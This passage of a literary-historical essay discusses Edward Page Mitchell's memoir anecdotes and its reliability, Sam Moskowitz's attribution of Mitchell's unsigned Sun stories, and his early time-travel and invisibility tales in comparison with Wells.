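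Mitchell gives Pratt a full paragraph of speech but introduces it with "in some such fashion as this", so readers know he reconstructed it. He then reports, as an unpublished contribution to political history, that Pratt stood aside for Ulysses Grant in 1868. The joke is partly at Pratt's expense, but Mitchell also asks how many perpetual candidates have been more sincere.

### The cigars

Mitchell makes fun of himself in the next story. While working for Dana and living in a Madison Avenue boarding house, he was arrested over a dollar's worth of cigars from Park & Tilford, a New York shop. The cashier had accused him, evidently of paying with a bad banknote. The note had passed through a beer hall in the basement of the Tribune building and then through the hands of several people who noticed nothing wrong with it.

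The commissioner dismissed the case at once. Mitchell's friends had come to court, more or less amused, and insisted on calling him "Forçat Mitchell", after the French word for convict. As they left, the cashier touched Mitchell on the elbow and told him, as severely as ever, that he still owed the firm a dollar.

The next day the senior partner, Mr. Park, came to the boarding house with abject apologies and a box of expensive cigars. "I know you smoke!" he said. Mitchell shook his hand but refused the cigars, because Dana had insisted on a claim for false arrest and the lawyers already had it. Once the two men had calmed down, they took the lawyers' advice and dropped the suit. The lawyers, Root & Bartlett, had also supplied the Sun's theatre reviews, which leads Mitchell to the next part of the chapter, on the critic who succeeded them.

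Mitchell calls the incident trifling but says it at least illustrates the kindness of the old New York policeman. The compliment seems sincere, since he blames the cashier and not the police. He is equally generous to Dana, whose insistence on the lawsuit he calls "paternal", though it could also be read as bad temper.

### The optimistic doctor

Dana also protects Mitchell in a story about Mitchell's health. When Mitchell was young, a gloomy doctor told him that he would probably die before the end of the decade unless he left at once for Colorado to farm sheep. Dana insisted that he see another doctor. The second doctor, an old specialist named Flint, wrote him a prescription and suggested that he might live longer.

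Forty years later Mitchell reproduced the prescription in his book. "Heaven bless the optimists!" he wrote, adding that they keep the world going in medicine, the pulpit, the editor's office and after-dinner speeches. The story is weak evidence for optimism, because Mitchell would not have written a memoir if the first doctor had been right.

### What Mitchell wrote about his fiction

On page 100, Mitchell recalls submitting "The Tachypomp" to Scribner's Monthly. His authorship was already public because the magazine had credited him at the time.

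It is not established whether Mitchell also names or claims any of his unsigned Sun stories in the memoir, so for now the book cannot be used as evidence for or against his authorship of any particular story.

He had no obvious reason to hide them. The 1884 anthology by Janvier and colleagues printed "The Ablest Man in the World" under his name, with a notice at the front that the stories appear "by authority of the authors or their representatives". So Mitchell, or somebody acting for him, had agreed to put his name to at least one unsigned story forty years before the memoir. He also wrote the introduction to O'Brien's history, which credits him with short stories in the Sun.

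The memoir is more useful on what Mitchell read before he wrote anything. He lists the contents of the family attic, including barrels of the New York Ledger (a popular story paper) and bundles of comic magazines ready for "whenever the hunger for mirth became urgent". The spare room had an illustrated history of the Jewish War and a large Bible that included the Apocrypha. The children read the Apocrypha for the story of Tobit, in which a fish's gall cures a blind man.

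He also read a series of articles arguing in earnest that Eleazer Williams, a missionary to the Indians, was the lost heir to the French throne. Mitchell's family believed that Williams was a distant relative, though Mitchell could not say whether they based this on genealogical research or on some "impulse of royalist yearning". The articles presented an improbable claim as a serious inquiry, as Mitchell later did with the dead fisherman in "Back from that Bourne". He could have learned the method from them as well as from Poe, but this is only a guess.

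### Madame Blavatsky

Mitchell was in a good position to write about Helena Blavatsky, a founder of the Theosophical Society, who said she was in touch with hidden spiritual masters. He interviewed her and became her friend, although he thought she was a fraud. On July 20, 1890, the Sun published *Blavatsky Unveiled!*, a full-page piece in which Elliott Coues accused her circle of committing fraud with "bogus Mahatmas". She sued both Coues and the paper.

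Her death in 1891 ended the case, but on September 26, 1892, the Sun still published a sketch of her life by William Q. Judge, one of her followers, with an editorial admitting that the paper had been "misled" into printing Coues's article. Mitchell, then on the editorial staff, privately agreed with the view the paper was retracting. The Sun's editorials were unsigned, so it is unclear from the retraction whether he had any part in it.

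### Reliability

Mitchell wrote about many of these events fifty or sixty years later. He often warns the reader when he is unsure, and he adds documents where he can find them. His account is strongest on things he saw himself and had no reason to embellish, such as the rioters cutting the hoses.

Mitchell's modesty can mislead as much as his memory. One example may be his claim of "provincial ignorance" of the Sun before he saw its reporter in Boston. He had spent part of his childhood in New York, where the Sun was one of the best-known papers. He may be right, since a wealthy household on Fifth Avenue might not have taken a cheap daily, or he may have exaggerated his provincialism to improve the joke.

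Some of the anecdotes are probably second-hand. In one, a Mr. Sanborn, browsing in Goodspeed's bookshop in Boston, overhears a stranger say that he owns all the volumes of Piranesi's engravings, and congratulates him on having something so valuable. The stranger is the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. Mitchell dates the encounter to "some years ago" and does not say that he was there, though he gives Sanborn's words in full. Open Letters Monthly treats it as something Mitchell witnessed as a young reporter in Boston, but Morgan was a small child then.

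Mitchell's loyalty is a bigger problem when he writes about Dana and the Sun, where he spent nearly his whole career. O'Brien's history appears to confirm much of what he says, but its description of Dana's office comes from Mitchell and so is not independent evidence.

Mitchell took part in the politics he describes. Dana's Sun bitterly opposed Cleveland, and in 1904, with Mitchell as editor, the paper endorsed Roosevelt in a single line, "Theodore! with all thy faults". His chapters on the two presidents are good evidence of how the Sun's editors saw them, but historians need other sources to judge whether the editors were right.

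### Reception

Mitchell kept a scrapbook of letters about the memoir, and it is now in the library of Bowdoin College, which he attended. The library's *Guide to the Edward Page Mitchell Papers* dates the letters from 1923 to 1926, so some may be older than the book. They should show what his correspondents thought of it, although people who write to an author tend to be admirers, and authors tend to keep the letters they like. The library also has his general correspondence and a second scrapbook, "My Book of Bowdoin in College and Afterwards", which a biographer could use to check the memoir's college chapters.

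The modern review in Open Letters Monthly praises Mitchell's "low-key puckish good humor" and the relish with which he tells old dinner-table stories, and recommends the book to anyone who can find a copy. The reviewer expected that to be difficult because he thought nobody would ever digitise the book, but the University of Michigan has since put all of it online.

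## How the unsigned stories were traced to Mitchell

During Mitchell's lifetime, only two of his stories were easy to find under his name, both in the Scribner's series *Stories by American Authors* (1884). "The Tachypomp" is in the volume by James and colleagues, and "The Ablest Man in the World" is in Volume 10, by Janvier and colleagues. The second credit matters more because the Sun had run that story unsigned.

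Neither story disappeared completely. Scribner's was still printing Volume 10 in 1896. The Century Magazine reprinted "The Tachypomp" in May 1913, with four illustrations, and Clifton Fadiman put it in his anthology *Fantasia Mathematica* in 1958.

The other stories had no byline, and nobody had indexed them. O'Brien reported in a 1918 history that Mitchell had written at least twenty stories for the Sun, but finding them would have meant going through more than five hundred Sunday papers. The news around them also made them easy to miss. "The Clock That Went Backward" came out on September 18, 1881, the day before President James Garfield died of gunshot wounds. DeVito (2012) notes in *"The Clock That Went Backward," by Edward Page Mitchell (1881)* that Garfield's condition was on the front page and the story was on page two.

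### Sam Moskowitz and the 1973 collection

Sam Moskowitz (1920–1997), an editor of frozen-food trade magazines and independent historian of science fiction, identified the stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Moskowitz, Sam* credits him with more original research in the field than any other scholar of his period, but adds that he sometimes withheld his sources.

Doubleday published *The Crystal Man*, Moskowitz's collection of Mitchell's stories, in 1973. It has thirty stories and a sixty-three-page essay, "Lost Giant of American Science Fiction". Its contents, as listed in Worlds Without End's *The Crystal Man*, match the usual list of Mitchell's fiction title for title, so that list cannot confirm Moskowitz's attributions. It includes any story he wrongly attributed to Mitchell and probably omits any he missed.

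The book makes his work hard to check. A reader's review on LibraryThing's *Edward Page Mitchell (1852–1927)* page calls the essay excellent but complains that it has no bibliography. The original publication details are scattered through the essay rather than listed beside the stories.

Moskowitz had help from Mitchell's family. In a comment on Tellers of Weird Tales' *Albert Page Mitchell (1852-1927)* (2012), a reader who says Mitchell's son Dana was their grandfather writes that Moskowitz became friends with Dana before publishing the book. Dana may have known which stories were his father's, or owned clippings of them. It is unclear what he gave Moskowitz, or what evidence Moskowitz had for each story.

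The Library of Congress has since put the Sun of these years online, so anyone can check a story's text and date and confirm that it ran unsigned, but not who wrote it. Mitchell's authorship of "The Tachypomp" and "The Ablest Man in the World" is secure because his name was on them in his lifetime. The attribution of most of the others still depends on Moskowitz.

The settings give some support for Mitchell's authorship. "The Clock That Went Backward" begins on the Sheepscot River, a few miles from his birthplace in Bath, and "Back from that Bourne" also takes place in Maine. But Dana encouraged his whole staff at the *Sun* to write fiction, and Garrett P. Serviss, the paper's night editor, later became a well-known science fiction writer, so a strange unsigned story in the *Sun* was not necessarily Mitchell's. Better evidence would help, though nobody seems to have proposed another author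 for any of the thirty stories.

### Wrong names and a wrong newspaper

Moskowitz also caused some confusion about the name of the man he had rediscovered. While editing a revival of the magazine Weird Tales, he ran "The Balloon Tree" in the Winter 1973 issue and "The Devilish Rat" in Summer 1974. Both stories carried the byline "Albert Page Mitchell", and the same name appeared on the covers.

Tellers of Weird Tales raises the possibility that Moskowitz was hiding his discovery until the book came out, but suggests he more likely confused Mitchell with a cousin, Albert G. Page. Secrecy would not explain the mistake in the second issue, which came out after the book. A later anthology of creature stories also credits "The Devilish Rat" to Albert. Moskowitz called Mitchell "Edgar" once in the essay, and SF Encyclopedia's entry on Moskowitz, updated in October 2025, still used that name.

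The mistaken belief that "The Tachypomp" first appeared in the Sun has also persisted. Writers who say there is no trace of the story in the Sun usually cite Michael Main's entry on it in the Internet Time Travel Database, dated December 2, 2024. Yet Main's general page on the author, *Edward Page Mitchell*, still describes it as the first of the anonymous Sun stories.

### "The Clock That Went Backward"

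Moskowitz claimed about ten firsts for Mitchell, including teleportation, a friendly alien and a mutant with superior powers. The best known are the time machine and the invisible man.

In "The Clock That Went Backward", the narrator and his cousin Harry visit their great-aunt Gertrude, who owns an eight-foot Dutch clock that Jan Lipperdam made in 1572. It has stood at a quarter past three for as long as they can remember. She says lightning ruined it and won't let them examine it. She tells stories about an ancestor who left Leiden for Plymouth Colony, and the boys imagine she is old enough to have lived through them. One night they catch her winding the clock. Its hands run backward while she talks to it. When it stops, she resets it to a quarter past three and falls dead. Harry inherits the clock, and her will sends both boys to the university at Leiden.

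The cousins' philosophy professor, Van Stopp, shows them where the Spanish breached the city wall on the last night of the siege of 1574. He argues that if nobody had found the breach in time for the citizens to defend it, Spain would have crushed the Dutch revolt and delayed religious liberty and self-government. In their third year, he visits their rooms during a storm and winds the clock, although they warn him about how Gertrude died. A ball of fire strikes the clock and throws him to the floor. The cousins run out of the house and find themselves in 1574.

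The city is starving, and a mob is demanding that the burgomaster surrender. He offers them his own flesh to eat instead. Harry rescues his daughter, Gertruyd, who kisses him. After an explosion that night, everyone knows the wall is down but not where. The narrator, who has seen the place with Van Stopp, leads the burgomaster to it. Harry is already there, fighting beside Lipperdam, who looks exactly like the professor. The narrator is wounded in the arm and loses consciousness.

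Three days later he is back in Van Stopp's lecture room with a bandaged arm, and the seat beside him is empty. The professor asks, "If cause produces effect, does effect never induce cause?"

The plot is a closed loop. The cousins know where the breach is because Van Stopp showed them, and he knew because Harry found it in 1574, so nobody ever discovers it independently. The trip changes nothing, because the history the boys learned already included Harry. Mitchell hints that Gertrude was Gertruyd and that Van Stopp was Lipperdam, but leaves readers to work out how either reached the nineteenth century. File 770's *Wandering Through the Public Domain #18* counts the story among the first in which time travellers cause a well-known historical event.

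Earlier stories had sent people into the past without a machine. In "Missing One's Coach", an anonymous 1838 story, a man waiting for a coach finds himself talking to the Venerable Bede, though he may be dreaming. In Pierre Boitard's *Paris avant les hommes* (1861), a demon takes the hero to prehistoric times. Edward Everett Hale, whom Mitchell had met as a young reporter, published "Hands Off", also in 1881. In it, a disembodied being saves Joseph from slavery and so changes the history of Egypt. Mitchell himself had written about a ghost from the future in "An Uncommon Sort of Spectre" (March 1879).

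The claim to the first time machine depends on whether the clock counts as one. Main calls it "a machine (or at least an artifact)" and points out that the cousins can't control where it takes them. The critic Andrew Sawyer doubts that a clock counts, and favours Enrique Gaspar's Spanish novel *El anacronópete* as the first.

| Story | Means of travel | Does somebody build it for time travel? | Do the travellers choose when to go? |
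|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, "The Clock That Went Backward" (1881) | Old clock, wound during a storm | Mitchell doesn't explain | No |
| Gaspar, *El anacronópete* (1887) | Large vessel | Yes | Yes |
| H. G. Wells, "The Chronic Argonauts" (1888) | Inventor's machine | Yes | Yes |
| Wells, *The Time Machine* (1895) | Inventor's machine | Yes | Yes |

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cautiously says that Mitchell's story "may well be the first" to use a mechanical device, which seems right. The first known vehicle designed for time travel is Gaspar's.

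Wells's novel and Mitchell's story both use a mechanism for time travel but otherwise have little in common. Wells's Time Traveller builds a machine, explains time as a fourth dimension and travels forward to the year 802,701. Mitchell's students go back three centuries by accident, to an event they have studied, and Van Stopp's explanation comes from the philosopher Hegel. Mitchell builds his plot on a paradox about cause and effect, which Wells does not use.

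### "The Crystal Man"

The Sun printed "The Crystal Man" on January 30, 1881, nearly eight months before the clock story. The narrator bumps into a stranger on a dark corner of Fifth Avenue and sees nobody inside the man's clothes. The stranger, Stephen Flack, had been the assistant of Professor Fröliker, a German expert on living tissue. Fröliker found a way to make tissue transparent by removing its colour, and Flack let him use it on his whole body. Fröliker died before he could change Flack back. Flack kills himself after Pandora Bliss, the woman he loves, rejects him because of his condition.

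This is said to be the first story in which science makes a man invisible. Stories had used magic to do it for more than two thousand years. In Plato's *Republic*, a ring makes its wearer invisible and so free to do as he likes. The closest earlier rival is "What Was It?" (1859) by Fitz-James O'Brien, in which the residents of a boarding house capture an invisible creature and compare it to glass. They look for a scientific explanation, but the creature is not a man and nobody has made it invisible. The claim for Mitchell's story therefore holds if it is limited to a man made invisible by science.

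Wells's *The Invisible Man* (1897) has better physics. A colourless body would still be visible, as a glass of water is, because light bends and partly reflects wherever it passes between materials with different refractive indices, a measure of how much each one slows light. When light in air strikes a surface head-on, the reflected fraction is ((n − 1) / (n + 1))², where n is the material's refractive index. Water has an index of about 1.33 and reflects 2 percent. A colourless man would still glint and would distort whatever was behind him. Wells's Griffin gives his body the same index as air, so n is 1 and the reflection is zero.

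Even then, the Russian science writer Yakov Perelman pointed out in 1913, an invisible man ought to be blind, because an eye has to absorb light to see. Wells may have known this, because when Griffin tries the process on a cat, part of its eyes stays visible.

Flack is the victim of an experiment and harms only himself, while Griffin invents his own process, robs and kills people, and plans a reign of terror before a mob beats him to death.

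### Did Wells read Mitchell?

Mitchell's time-travel story appeared seven years before Wells's "The Chronic Argonauts" and fourteen years before *The Time Machine*. His invisibility story preceded Wells's by sixteen years. These dates don't show that Wells had read him.

Moskowitz argued that Wells may have taken some of his most famous ideas from Mitchell. LibraryThing's reviewer finds this speculative but plausible, citing similarities between the stories and the large transatlantic trade in reprints. Because there was no international copyright, a British editor could reprint a story from an American newspaper without paying for it. Wells could therefore have read one of Mitchell's unsigned stories without knowing who wrote it.

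Pigment matters in both stories. Fröliker's process begins with it, and Griffin, an albino, has very little to remove. But any writer who thought seriously about making a body transparent would soon have to deal with its colour, so Wells could have arrived at this idea independently. He also had a closer model for the optics in "Stella" (1895), by the British mathematician Charles Howard Hinton, where a woman becomes invisible because her body refracts light differently.

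Wells traced the novel to "The Perils of Invisibility", a comic ballad by W. S. Gilbert about a man who vanishes while his clothes remain visible. Plato's *Republic*, which he read as an adolescent, was another influence. Writers do forget or conceal what they have borrowed, so Mitchell may still have influenced the novel, but these other sources account for some of what his influence might otherwise explain.

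Wells was fourteen and living in England when both stories appeared. He would have needed to see a reprint, and nobody seems to have found a British reprint of either story or a letter in which Wells mentions them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests only that Mitchell's work in general "may have influenced H G Wells and others". Even that is generous given the present evidence. The Mitchell stories Wells could most easily have found were the two in Scribner's anthologies, and neither has a time traveller or an invisible man.
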